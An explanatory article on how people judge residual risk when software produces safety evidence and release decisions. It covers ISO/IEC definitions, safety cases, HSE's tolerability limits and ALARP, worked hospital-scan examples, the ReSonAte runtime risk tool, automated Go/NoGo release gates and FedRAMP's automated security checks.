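# Human judgement of residual risk in automated assurance

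## What residual risk and automated assurance are

Residual risk is the risk that remains after people have put controls in place against a hazard and have evidence that the controls work. Automated assurance is the use of software to produce, check or update safety evidence, risk estimates, or written arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Controls seldom eliminate a risk, so when an organisation considers releasing a system, somebody has to decide whether the residual risk is tolerable. Software now supplies much of the material for that decision, and in some development pipelines it blocks or permits the release without a human decision.

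Much of the vocabulary comes from two bodies that publish technical standards for most industries, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their joint guide for writers of safety standards, *Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC, 2014), deals with harm to people, property and the environment. ISO's guideline 31000 (2018) covers every kind of risk an organisation faces. A companion vocabulary defines the terms, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) is an identical national edition of that vocabulary. Some of the wording may change, since a committee is reviewing a draft third edition of ISO's *Risk management*.

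### From hazard to residual risk

If a small child lives at a house with a garden swimming pool, the water is a hazard, meaning a potential source of harm, and the harm is drowning. Risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity. ISO/IEC break the probability down into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. For the pool, these are how often the child plays in the garden, how often the child gets to the water and falls in, and whether an adult is close enough to pull the child out.

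A control is any measure that changes one of these quantities. A fence with a self-closing gate makes a fall less likely, and an adult in a chair by the water makes a rescue more likely. Filling the pool with earth removes the hazard. ISO/IEC give design changes of that sort the highest priority, followed by guards and protective devices, and then information for users. They use this order because even well-designed guards fail or people defeat them, and users may not follow instructions.

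Inherent risk is the risk before any controls are in place, such as the risk to a child near an unfenced swimming pool with no adult watching. Residual risk is what remains once the fence is up and an adult is supervising. Neither the ISO/IEC guide nor the ISO vocabulary has an entry for inherent risk, and the figure is often hypothetical because few systems run without any protection. It is still useful for deciding how much scrutiny a system needs. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for evaluating AI systems that has not yet been validated, uses it this way. A system that could do severe or irreversible harm counts as high-consequence, and adding a control does not lower the classification.

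How much risk a control removes is harder to determine than the arithmetic suggests. ISO/IEC defines residual risk as the risk remaining once the reduction measures "have been implemented", and a fence meets that condition as soon as it is built. But if the family props the gate open every summer, the fence removes very little risk. According to a note in the Bureau of Indian Standards vocabulary, controls do not always have the effect that people intended or assumed. Srivastava therefore gives a safeguard credit only when tests show that it works under realistic failure, and the definition at the start of this section follows the same stricter rule.

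The vocabulary also includes a note that residual risk can contain unidentified risk. For example, perhaps nobody considered that the pool cover collects rainwater and looks solid to a three-year-old. A program that calculates risk from a list of hazards covers only those hazards, however quickly or carefully it does so, but the owner's residual risk also includes the risk from any hazards missing from the list.

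### Estimating, evaluating and accepting

People use "risk assessment" loosely for three acts. Estimation is working out how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Evaluation is comparing that estimate with a criterion. Acceptance is the decision, by someone with the authority to make it, to go ahead with the risk that remains.

Estimation can often take the form of a calculation. Srivastava writes the expected loss from one kind of failure, for each use of a given system, as a product:

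expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × average severity of the harm

Controls mainly affect the middle term. Suppose, using invented figures, that a software agent handling refunds issues a wrong refund for one request in 100, a separate check stops nine of every ten wrong refunds, and each one that gets through costs $200 on average. The residual risk from this failure is 0.01 × 0.1 × 200, or 20 cents a request. Without the check it would be $2. The formula is true by definition once its terms are fixed, but it can't be used for forecasting without evidence for each term. It also leaves out harm that occurs without a failure, such as when a customer misuses an agent that is working as designed. Srivastava treats such cases separately and declines to put prices on injuries or lost rights so that they can be added to financial losses.

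Deciding whether 20 cents is tolerable requires a criterion from outside the calculation. ISO asks an organisation to specify how much risk, and of what type, it may take, and to set criteria that reflect its values, objectives, resources and obligations and take account of stakeholders' views. For safety, ISO/IEC define tolerable risk as the level "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society". Some criteria are numerical limits, which people choose and a program can then compare with the estimate. Others are legal tests, such as the British requirement to bring a risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two specialists in safety-critical software, call setting the tolerable level a social and political issue because it depends on who bears the risk and who benefits. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), they observe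 that people seem to tolerate deaths from cars more readily than deaths from aircraft or trains.

The Bureau of Indian Standards text describes risk acceptance as an "informed decision to take a particular risk", and defines a risk owner as the person or entity with both the accountability and the authority to manage the risk. Risk evaluation informs this decision but does not determine it. ISO lists several steps that may follow a comparison with the criteria, including doing nothing further, considering more treatment, carrying out more analysis and reconsidering the objectives. The parents might learn that their fence meets every local rule and still decide to drain the pool until the child can swim. Accepted risks remain subject to monitoring and review.

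The terminology is confusing. ISO/IEC treat "acceptable" and "tolerable" as synonyms and have no separate term for the act of accepting, so a reader can easily take "the risk is acceptable" to mean that somebody has accepted it. The *Risk Lexicon* (2021), produced by two expert panels for Britain's product-safety regulator, the Office for Product Safety and Standards, defines evaluation as combining the result of an assessment with policy considerations, which can include public perception and political concerns. ISO treats analysis and evaluation as parts of risk assessment, whereas the British lexicon places evaluation after assessment and uses "risk analysis" to cover the whole process. A screen headed "risk assessment: complete" could therefore mean that a program has produced an estimate, or that it has also compared the estimate with a limit, but it should never be read as meaning that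 a risk owner has accepted the risk.

### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The broader term "assurance case" covers properties other than safety. In the form that Bloomfield and Rushby describe, an argument divides a top claim into smaller claims, and evidence supports the lowest ones. For the pool, the top claim might be that a child under five cannot reach the water alone. The smaller claims would be that no such child can climb the fence and that the gate always latches, with measurements and test records as evidence. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt part of the case, such as the possibility that the child could drag a garden chair to the fence. The author of the case can refute the defeater, change the garden so that it no longer applies, or leave it as a residual doubt.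 Bloomfield and Rushby require every defeater in a finished case to be refuted or accepted as a residual risk, so an unanswered doubt should reach somebody who can judge how much it matters.

They also separate two judgements that an assurance case must provide: how safe the system is, and how confident anyone can be in that assessment. An aircraft component might have a claimed probability of failure below one in a billion per hour, and the assessors might be 95 per cent confident in the claim, meaning they expect to be wrong one time in twenty. The failure figure comes from reliability analysis, while the confidence figure rests on expert judgement. A very low failure rate is of little use if the grounds for it are weak, and readers of an automated report that gives only the rate cannot tell whether they are.

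Safety cases are familiar in aviation and nuclear engineering. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), several leading AI developers refer to them in their risk frameworks, though adoption is limited and experts still dispute whether the method suits general-purpose systems. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written largely within the US Department of Defense, counts a system as "assured" only when the relevant stakeholders have enough confidence in its top-level claim and have accepted the case for it.

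### Three kinds of automation

The most common arrangement in software development is a pipeline that runs tests each time a programmer changes the system, records the results and applies a release gate, a rule that stops the change if a measured value falls outside its limit. *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, 2026) describes a prototype that builds a "living safety case" from such results and blocks any deployment that breaks a safety policy set in advance. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026) cites a system that turns obligations under the EU's AI Act into 43 machine-checkable criteria, which its makers tried on two enterprise deployments. Pipelines can also monitor a system after release. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) links safety claims to live measurements, using a government system for evaluating tenders as its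 case study.

These pipelines perform evaluation in the narrow sense of comparing a value with a limit. They do this reliably, but the comparison does not show whether the limit is still right. *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates* (2026) separates policy from evidence in its design because a change in an organisation's risk appetite can change what the same evidence means. If a gate releases a system with no person present, whoever wrote the rule has in effect accepted the risk beforehand, without seeing the evidence.

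Another kind of program updates a risk estimate while the system is running. This matters for a self-driving car because fog or a failed sensor can change the risk. *Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes one such tool, ReSonAte. Engineers first map the threats that could lead to a hazard and the barriers that could stop them, then use calibration data to estimate how often each threat arises and how often each barrier holds in different conditions. During driving, the program looks up the values for current conditions, computes a hazard rate λ, and gives the likelihood of the hazard over a time t as 1 − e^(−λt). For example, at an invented rate of 0.01 per minute, the likelihood over ten minutes of driving would be about 9.5 per cent. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the calibration data match real driving conditions.

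Language models can automate work that people used to do by writing and arguing. They can draft lists of hazards, propose severity ratings, write parts of a safety case or look for defeaters in someone else's. Their prose can be persuasive without being right. On *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark of 3,000 hazard analyses from the car industry, nine leading models were clearly better at describing plausible hazards than at rating the risks as the industry's standard requires. This matters for risk estimation because a reviewer who finds the hazards convincing may also trust the ratings beside them.

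### Where the person stands

A system has a human in the loop if it cannot proceed until a person has decided, and a human on the loop if it proceeds by itself while a person watches and can intervene. These terms are common but seldom formally defined. Kapusta and colleagues use both, along with "out of the loop", but none of the three is among the thirteen terms they define.

One project can use both arrangements at different steps. *Towards Assurance Closure in AI-Native Large-Scale Agile Software Development* (2026) describes a coding agent that may prepare a change but not merge it into the shared code. With stronger evidence, the agent may also merge the change, but a human must still approve deployment. The person is then on the loop for merging and in the loop for deployment.

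Neither label guarantees much about the quality of the decision. Srivastava gives the example of an approval step that reviewers treat as a formality, and holds that a person can intervene effectively only with enough information, time, competence, authority and independence. A reviewer given ninety seconds and a green tick counts as in the loop but may have no real chance to disagree. Automated assurance therefore raises two questions: which of the three acts (estimating a risk, evaluating it and accepting it) can software perform, and what must a person do with the result?

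## Judging whether a residual risk is acceptable in its context

Suppose two hospitals use the same program to sort scans so that radiologists read the urgent ones first. All the figures here are invented. The program misses one urgent finding in 5,000 scans, and each hospital runs 20,000 scans a year, so each can expect four misses a year. At hospital A, radiologists read every scan on the same day and catch 90 per cent of the misses in time. At hospital B, low-priority scans can wait until after the weekend, and staff catch only 25 per cent in time. The supplier offers both hospitals an extra check that would halve the misses for £60,000 a year.

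| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Misses a year | 4 | 4 |
| Share that staff catch in time | 90% | 25% |
| Harms a year | 0.4 | 3 |
| Harms a year that the check would avert | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Cost of the check per harm averted | £300,000 | £40,000 |

A test report on the program would give both hospitals the same figure, one miss in 5,000 scans. Whether each hospital should accept that rate depends on facts about the hospital that the report does not contain, and on how the people in charge weigh them.

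### How the setting changes the risk

The number of people affected depends on exposure as well as the failure rate. A clinic that ran 1,000 scans a year with the same program would expect one miss every five years. It also matters which people the rate covers. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, assesses risk for a "hypothetical person", often the one most exposed to the hazard. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), which explains how HSE makes decisions, gives the example of a child who is always in the house nearest to a nuclear plant. At hospital B, the average risk of harm across all 20,000 patients scanned is about 1 in 6,700. If only 400 of them have an urgent finding, the risk to each of those 400 is 1 in 133.

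The chance that somebody catches the failure explains the whole difference between A and B. This chance can change even if the program doesn't. If A let its low-priority scans wait over the weekend as B does, A's harms could rise from 0.4 to 3 a year. Srivastava proposes measuring the chance by causing failures on purpose, with the control on and then off. In his hypothetical example, 12 of 40 failures lead to harm without the control and 1 of 80 with it, which suggests that the control lets through about 4 per cent of the harm. With so few trials, however, a cautious estimate divides the upper bound on the harm rate with the control by the lower bound without it, and this supports only the claim that the control lets through no more than 41 per cent.

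A second person who checks the scans may add less protection than multiplying the two people's miss rates would suggest. If a radiologist overlooks 10 per cent of the program's misses and a ward doctor overlooks 20 per cent, both will overlook 2 per cent, provided their errors are independent. But if both relax when they see a "routine" label, they may overlook the same cases. When the dependence between the two checks is unknown, Srivastava's bounds put the share that both overlook between zero and 10 per cent.

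Severity matters because a late diagnosis can mean a few more days of pain or a death. An average can make a disaster look small. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340, with a probability of 1 in 100,000 a year. Over the plant's 25-year life, the expected harm is £9,283 at 2003 values. Srivastava therefore asks for a "stressed loss" beside the expected one. Evaluators describe a severe but plausible scenario and ask whether the organisation could withstand it, without having to assign it a probability. For the hospitals, the scenario might be a faulty update that labels every head scan "routine" for a weekend.

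People also care about who bears a risk and who gains from it. Research that HSE reviewed found that they tolerate a risk less when others impose it on them, when they cannot control it, or when it falls unevenly. In the late 1990s, gas incidents killed about one person in 1.5 million a year in Great Britain, an average risk that HSE would usually regard as very low. The deaths still caused public concern, partly because some landlords put their tenants, often young people, at greater risk by skipping cheap safety checks. HSE responded with enforcement and publicity. The scan program also shifts risk between patients. Those whose urgent findings it detects see a doctor sooner, while those whose urgent findings it misses may wait longer than in an ordinary queue.

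Whether a risk is reasonable to run depends partly on the alternatives. If hospital B had eight such harms a year before it bought the program, three would be an improvement. But B might do better by paying a radiologist to read scans at weekends. If that raised its catch rate to A's level, it would prevent 2.6 harms a year, more than the supplier's check would. According to HSE, an organisation with several reasonable options should take the one that leaves the lowest residual risk, and may not choose a less protective one just because it is much cheaper.

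Timing can also change the alternatives. In 2001 HSE advised against most new housing near hazardous plants where a resident's risk would exceed 10 in a million a year, although its general upper limit for the public was 100 in a million. The two figures are not exactly equivalent, because the planning assessment also counts dangerous doses that do not kill. HSE chose the stricter test because turning down proposed houses costs little compared with altering existing ones.

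Separate risks add up. If hospital A ran twelve programs that each caused 0.4 harms a year, it would expect 4.8 harms a year, even if every program had passed its own review. Srivastava points out that expected losses add this way whether or not the failures are independent, as long as nobody counts a loss twice. Independence does affect how bad the worst years are, since one supplier's faulty update could disable several programs at once. HSE holds that society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each, so two hospitals with the same expected total may still face different judgements.

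### Harm without a failure, and harm that nobody has measured

The four misses a year cover only one way the program can hurt patients. Srivastava's R-BED method estimates harm separately for three pathways: failure, intended behaviour and misuse. For failure, it uses the formula already applied to the refund agent.

Intended behaviour can cause harm when the system does exactly what its designers specified. The scan program might correctly move urgent scans to the front and thereby delay a patient whose slow-growing tumour then spreads. No failure rate enters this calculation:

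expected loss = P(harm from intended behaviour) × average severity

Misuse occurs when somebody uses the system for a purpose its designers did not intend. For example, a doctor might learn which words on a request form raise a scan's priority and add them for every patient. Here the formula is:

expected loss = P(attempt) × P(success, given the attempt and the controls) × average severity

People adapt to a system and its controls, so Srivastava treats an estimate for misuse as valid only for the version and level of effort that evaluators tested. Each pathway also needs its own controls. For example, the supplier's check would halve the misses but would not help the patient with the slow-growing tumour.

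Before testing, evaluators judge materiality to decide how thoroughly to test. Materiality is how significant the system's purpose, exposure and possible consequences are. Residual risk, by contrast, applies to one specified configuration, including its controls. If the control is the staff's second look, hospitals A and B have the same inherent risk from missed findings but different residual risks.

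Under Srivastava's rules, evaluators must record residual risk as an upper bound or as an explicit abstention, and never silently as zero. The rule matters most when a test finds nothing wrong. If n independent trials produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate at confidence c is:

upper bound = 1 − (1 − c)^(1/n)

At 95 per cent confidence, 29 trials without a failure are enough to conclude that the failure rate is below 1 in 10. It takes 299 to conclude that it is below 1 in 100, and 2,995 for 1 in 1,000. A hospital that tried the program on 299 scans without a miss could therefore rule out only rates above 1 in 100, which at 20,000 scans a year would still allow up to 200 misses a year. To support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 5,000, it would need nearly 15,000 scans without a miss, drawn from the conditions in which it will use the program.

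Sometimes there is no evidence from which to calculate a bound. If neither hospital has studied the patients whose scans move down the queue, the entry for that pathway should be an abstention, so that anyone comparing the total with a limit can see that the total omits it. Srivastava does not allow a system to go into full use while a claim about a high-consequence harm is unresolved. An organisation also may not record a risk as smaller on the grounds that it has accepted the risk or insured against it.

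HSE warns that decisions based on worst cases systematically overestimate risk, and can alarm people needlessly or lead to disproportionate spending on safety. For example, a hospital could reject a useful program because the upper bound is 200 misses a year, when the true number is four. The best estimate should therefore appear beside the upper bound, with the number of trials behind it.

### The tolerability limits and ALARP

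HSE's framework for judging risks has three regions. Risks in the top region are unacceptable whatever the benefits, except in unusual circumstances such as emergency rescue. Risks in the bottom region are "broadly acceptable", comparable to those that people regard as trivial in daily life. The tolerable region lies between them and covers risks that people put up with for the sake of a benefit. ISO/IEC treats "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms, but HSE uses "tolerable" to mean that society as a whole is willing to live with the risk, even though some people would object to bearing it.

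For deaths, HSE gave these boundaries in 2001:

| Frequency | What it marks |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 a year | Upper limit of tolerable risk for an individual worker |
| 1 in 10,000 a year | Upper limit for a member of the public who bears the risk "in the wider interest of society" |
| 1 in a million a year | Boundary between tolerable and broadly acceptable, for workers and public alike |
| 1 in 5,000 a year | Upper limit for an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site |

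HSE intends these figures as guidelines, not rigid benchmarks. The upper limits for individuals rarely decide a case, because the risks in most industries are well below them. In construction, for instance, about 1 worker in 21,000 died in 1999–2000.

The same program can fall into different regions at different hospitals. If every harm were a death and each patient had one scan a year, the average patient's annual risk would be 1 in 50,000 at A, which is tolerable, and about 1 in 6,700 at B, which is above the limit for the public. The supplier's check would reduce the risk at B to about 1 in 13,300. However, HSE set these limits for risks from work activities, and a hospital might reasonably choose others for patients who themselves benefit from the scan.

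Risks in the middle region, below the upper limit, are tolerable only if they are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), as Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues point out in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*. Edwards v National Coal Board (1949), which concerned the roof and sides of a road in a mine, is the leading case on what is reasonably practicable. The Court of Appeal held that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a measure only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them. The owner must therefore still take a measure whose burden somewhat exceeds its benefit.

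HSE's checklist expresses the test as a ratio. A measure is not reasonably practicable if:

cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor

The factor starts at 1 and rises with the risk. The courts have given no authoritative ruling on how to set it, and HSE has no algorithm for it. HSE's nuclear specialists start from figures that HSE gave to a public inquiry in 1987: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. For the chemical plant, HSE considers a factor above 10 unlikely, so the company might reasonably have to spend up to about £93,000 to eliminate an expected harm of £9,283.

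Most decisions do not need this calculation. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that the regulator can usually refer to good practice that it has already agreed with the people concerned, and that it uses more formal techniques for high hazards and for complex or novel situations. An organisation also cannot use a favourable ratio to justify departing from relevant good practice. If such practice already included the supplier's check, hospital A could refuse it only by showing that it had something at least as effective. Hospital B could not cite a tight budget as a reason to refuse, because HSE disregards an organisation's ability to pay.

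### Whether hospital A should buy the check

To apply the ratio, the hospitals must first put a value on averting a harm. Suppose they choose £100,000. At B the check averts 1.5 harms a year, worth £150,000, for £60,000, so B should buy it. At A it averts 0.2 harms, worth £20,000, so the cost is three times the benefit. Somebody has to judge whether a ratio of 3 is "gross". HSE's rules of thumb were not designed for clinical software, but applying them here shows how much the decision depends on the factor chosen. A could refuse the check under the factor of 2 for low public risks, but would have to buy it under the factor of 10 for high ones.

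More data would help with part of this. Hospital A's ratio depends on its 90 per cent catch rate, but at four misses a year it would take ten years to collect 40 cases. If staff caught 36 of those, the upper bound on the share they let through would be about 21 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. At that bound the check would avert about 0.43 harms a year, and the ratio would fall from 3 to 1.4. According to HSE's checklist, some inputs may be wrong by a factor of three or more. Unless the analysis already uses the extreme value, a ratio that exceeds the disproportion factor by a smaller multiple is not a compelling reason to refuse a measure. A ratio of 3 is only 1.5 times a disproportion factor of 2, so it would not be a compelling reason.

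Patient records could also show how serious the harms are, but not what averting them is worth. In 2001 HSE valued the prevention of a death at about £1 million. It derived the figure from what people will pay for small reductions in risk; cutting the risk of death by 1 in 100,000 is worth about £10 to an average person. If the harms at A were deaths, the check would be worth £200,000 a year at that value, and A should buy it. HSE still recommends testing how much a result depends on such values, and its *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* describes the uncertainties in the 2024/25 figures as considerable. Surveys can measure what people would pay, but whether a hospital should follow the results is a value judgement.

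Choosing a criterion also takes judgement. HSE distinguishes three pure types that regulators use or combine. A utility-based criterion compares costs with benefits, and A would refuse the check if the comparison had no bias towards safety. A technology-based criterion requires state-of-the-art controls whatever the circumstances, so A would have to buy the check if it were state of the art. An equity-based criterion gives everyone a right to a certain level of protection. A's patients may already have that protection, but B's may lack it even after B buys the check, since they would still suffer 1.5 harms a year, nearly four times as many as A's patients do now. HSE's framework draws on all three.

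The answer can also depend on which sites are assessed together. If one organisation ran both hospitals and bought two checks for £120,000, it would avert 1.7 harms worth £170,000, and the combined cost-to-benefit ratio of 0.7 would seem to justify both purchases. HSE wants organisations to consider the whole system, but also to assess each location separately when a measure would cost too much to apply everywhere. Britain's rail regulator, ORR, judges disproportion for each activity and does not let a company add up the cost across all its similar equipment. Under ORR's approach, the easy case for buying the check at B would not affect the judgement about A.

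### Fixing the criterion in advance

An organisation could make all these judgements once, write them down as limits, and leave each comparison to a program. Fixing a limit in advance prevents a team from adjusting it to suit its result. Srivastava, for example, requires evaluators to set the highest tolerable failure rate before a test, and to count the claim as supported only if the upper bound of the result does not exceed that rate. Fixed criteria also make decisions more consistent. Under its 2001 planning rules, HSE advised against most housing above a risk of 10 in a million a year and raised no safety objection below 1 in a million, which left closer scrutiny for the cases in between. If the hospitals agreed on £100,000 per harm and a factor of 2, a program could work out that A need not buy the check.

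Some criteria are hard to put in that form. In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) hold that the residual risk of an automated vehicle must be acceptable according to "valid societal or moral concepts". They obtained this wording by inverting the definition of unreasonable risk in ISO 26262, a safety standard for the car industry. Somebody must decide what crash rate society would accept, such as that of the average driver or that of a sober and attentive one. They must also decide whether the vehicle may pose a greater risk to pedestrians if it makes its passengers safer. A limit on injuries might also leave out harms that matter to the public, such as obstructing an emergency crew.

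HSE's limit for accidents that kill 50 people came from a study of the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to people living nearby, and after improvements ministers judged the risk to be just tolerable. The limit is therefore based on a political decision about a particular place. HSE applies it directly only to major industrial installations and warns that it may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. Anyone who applies a published limit to a new technology must likewise judge whether the cases are alike.

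A fixed limit can also become outdated. HSE notes that public expectations change, and that people may tolerate risks in wartime that they would not tolerate in peacetime. For automated driving, Nolte and colleagues add that developers cannot foresee every situation on the road. If evidence from the field shows that developers underestimated a risk, they must re-evaluate it, and in severe cases take the whole fleet off the road until they have dealt with the problem.

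A change in who bears the risk may call for a new limit even when the estimate stays the same. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, covered major chemical hazards and allowed assessors to raise the disproportion factor where a site was near a hospital or large numbers of children or elderly people. If hospital A began scanning children, a program could update the expected harms and might again calculate a ratio of 3. The hospital would still have to decide whether the factor of 2 it chose for adults was high enough for children.

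## Automating the calculation and the release decision

Once an organisation has expressed its criterion as a limit, a program can repeatedly recalculate the risk and compare it with that limit. Some programs do this while a vehicle is moving, and others do it each time a developer changes the software. The programs in this section use ordinary formulas and fixed rules, so an engineer can check their arithmetic by hand, but the results still depend on choices people made before the program ran.

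### Updating the risk while a vehicle is moving

ReSonAte, the tool that recalculates a self-driving car's chance of a collision as conditions change, dates from 2021. Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ReSonAte*, based it on bow-tie diagrams, which safety engineers use to show how an event can lead to harm. The left side of the diagram shows threats, the middle shows the moment when control is lost, and the right side shows the consequences. Barriers lie along the paths between them. In the car example, one threat is a slower vehicle ahead. The neural network that drives the car should slow down in time. If it doesn't, the car is approaching too fast, and only the automatic emergency brake can prevent a collision. For this one threat, the calculation is:

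collision rate = threat rate × P(network fails to slow down) × P(emergency brake fails)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the car meets one slower vehicle a minute, and that the network's chance of failure is 0.1 and the brake's is 0.05. The collision rate is 1 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.005 a minute. If heavy rain then makes the radar noisier and mud covers a camera, the network's chance of failure might rise to 0.3 and the brake's to 0.2. The collision rate would then be 0.06 a minute, twelve times as high.

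The chances of failure come from simulation. For the slower-vehicle threat, Hartsell and colleagues ran 300 scenarios with no other threat present, while the weather and the camera faults varied. For each condition that is either present or absent, such as a blocked camera, they estimated:

P(barrier fails) = (failures + 1) ÷ (scenarios + 2)

The added numbers keep the estimate above zero when no test fails. After 299 scenarios without a failure, the estimate would be 1 in 301. Srivastava's upper bound for the same 299 trials is 1 in 100, so using a cautious estimate instead of a best estimate can triple the result. ReSonAte uses the best estimate and lists confidence bounds as future work.

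Engineers usually estimate residual risk once, at the design stage, and the safety case cites that figure. With ReSonAte, they set a maximum acceptable rate for each severity class, and the program continually compares the current rate with that limit. If the limit were 0.01 collisions a minute, the car in the example would meet it in clear weather and exceed it in the rain. The program could then mark the corresponding claim in the safety case as invalid, and the car would carry out a contingency plan such as stopping.

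Multiplying the chances of failure assumes that the barriers fail independently once the program has accounted for the known conditions. Rain need not break this assumption, because the program can allow for its effect on each barrier. A power fault that disables the cameras and the radar together would break it if no monitor detected the fault. In the clear-weather example, if the brake failed only when the network had also failed, the collision rate would be 0.05 a minute, ten times the calculated figure.

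Hartsell and colleagues compared the estimates with the outcomes of 608 simulated drives. The changing estimate fitted the collisions better than one fixed rate, with a log-likelihood of −709.8 against −740.7 (closer to zero is better). This was a demanding comparison because they had calculated the fixed rate from those same collisions. The program's estimates tended to be too high when they exceeded one collision a minute. Each risk calculation took 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that check the cameras and the surroundings lengthened each control cycle from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds.

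The simulated car crashed about 0.83 times a minute, so the test provides little evidence of how accurate the risk estimates would be for a car that crashes once in millions of miles. The developers acknowledge that random sampling would rarely produce the unusual combinations of faults and weather that cause crashes in a mature system. They reported no results for the step that invalidates a claim, so the experiment supports the risk estimates but not any particular limit.

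### Replacing human approval with a policy

Zhao applies a similar idea to the release of AI software. In traditional assurance, a person approves each change. Zhao's framework, presented at the AAAI-26 conference, replaces that approval with a policy function that returns either "Go" or "NoGo". Zhao proposes this because a certification process that takes years cannot keep up with a team that releases a new model every week or every day.

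The inputs are records that Zhao calls formal safety assertions. Each one names a property, describes it in words, and gives the metric, the measured value, the evidence and the context. For example, a record might give an image classifier's accuracy under a specified attack as 0.85. The evidence would include the test log and a cryptographic hash, which is a code computed from the model that no longer matches if anybody alters the model. The context would list the dataset and software version, so that nobody applies the score to a different set-up.

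Rules then combine the records. Zhao's case study is a chatbot that looks up documents before it answers. Its developers merge 8,000 documents rated 0.95 for factual accuracy with 2,000 from a less reliable source rated 0.80. The pipeline calculates the accuracy of the merged collection without a fresh evaluation:

(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) ÷ 10,000 = 0.92

This average gives every document equal weight, but users may draw on some documents more than others. If half of their questions drew on the new documents, the average accuracy behind the answers would be 0.875. A gate with a minimum of 0.90 would pass the equally weighted average but fail this one, so whoever chose the weights could have decided the outcome.

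Another rule covers models that vote on an answer. If two models have robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6, the rule gives the pair the lower score, 0.6. Zhao calls this conservative, but whether it is depends on how the vote works. If the pair is right only when both models are right, and the models fail on different inputs, the correct score could be as low as 0.4.

Some records count only if others hold. The chatbot's retrieval score is valid only if the training run finished properly, which Zhao defines as an error measure staying below 0.05 for the last ten passes through the data. A high score from a broken training run therefore cannot open the gate. In Zhao's sample policy, the result is "Go" only if all of these conditions hold:

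- the documents have the required accuracy certificate;
- the retrieval score is above 0.90;
- the score for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, is above 0.95.

The policy continues to apply after release. In the case study, a monitoring service checks 1,000 live answers and finds that the rate of factual errors has risen from 2 to 5 per cent. A rate of 3 per cent or more triggers an alert to the engineers, and a rate above 4 per cent makes the pipeline restore the previous version. Fifty errors in 1,000 answers are compatible with a true rate from about 3.8 to 6.5 per cent, so the evidence for the alert is stronger than for the rollback. Zhao suggests that the errors rose because users had begun asking about topics that the documents covered poorly, in which case the previous version might do no better. An engineer who read the failed answers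 could notice this, but the pipeline would restore the previous version anyway.

These numbers are all illustrative. Zhao presents the case study as a proof of concept, and did not compare the gate's decisions with those of human reviewers or count how often the gate was wrong. The case study shows that a pipeline can apply such a policy, but not that the policy makes releases safer. Zhao also proposes an exception for qualities that are hard to measure with simple metrics, such as alignment with human values. An expert would sign a written review of these qualities, and the policy could require that signature as well as the automated scores.

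### Automated evidence in US government cloud security

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) assesses the security of cloud services for US government agencies. Its newer route, 20x, uses continuous automated checks instead of long written accounts of each security control. FedRAMP granted the first four pilot authorisations, now called "certifications", in July 2025 (FedRAMP, 2025). According to a law firm's summary (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026), the current rules took effect for new 20x certifications on 4 July 2026, and the older route will close to new applicants on 11 June 2027. On 2 November 2026, FedRAMP announced the first full 20x certification in Class C, one of its four main classes (FedRAMP, 2026).

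The checks cover "key security indicators" that FedRAMP chose in advance. For Class C, FedRAMP (2026) requires at least two automated methods of checking each indicator. Both methods may still miss the same problem, for instance if they take their list of servers from the same incomplete inventory.

Software is well suited to assessing some of the indicators in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026), including those on logging every change to the service and testing how its machines are configured. Others concern whether staff training works and whether executives support security. A program can count how many employees finished a course, but a person has to judge whether they now handle suspicious emails differently. The indicator called "Preventing Residual Risk" concerns only unwanted elements left behind after a change.

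Passing the checks does not automatically certify a service. A Class C applicant also needs an independent assessment completed within the previous three months, and its application must show the service's state as verified within the previous seven days. The provider remains accountable for the accuracy of the whole application, including information from an outside tool. Once a service is certified, FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026) encourage automated monitoring but leave each agency to make its own risk-based decisions. FedRAMP has therefore automated much of the evidence but has not adopted anything like Zhao's "Go".

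FedRAMP ran a pilot from November 2025 to March 2026 that drew 14 qualifying submissions. FedRAMP (2026) reported that its reviews went faster when providers clearly defined what counted as a failed check and when assessors had read the code that performed the checks. However, the assessors were unsure how deeply and broadly to test. These are FedRAMP's observations of its own pilot, and they concern the speed and ease of certification. They do not show whether services certified this way suffer fewer breaches.

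### Carrying confidence up through a safety case

The gates described so far compare measurements with limits. Software can also calculate the confidence in a safety case's top claim from the confidence in the smaller claims. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) tried two ways of doing this on part of a safety case about cyber attacks.

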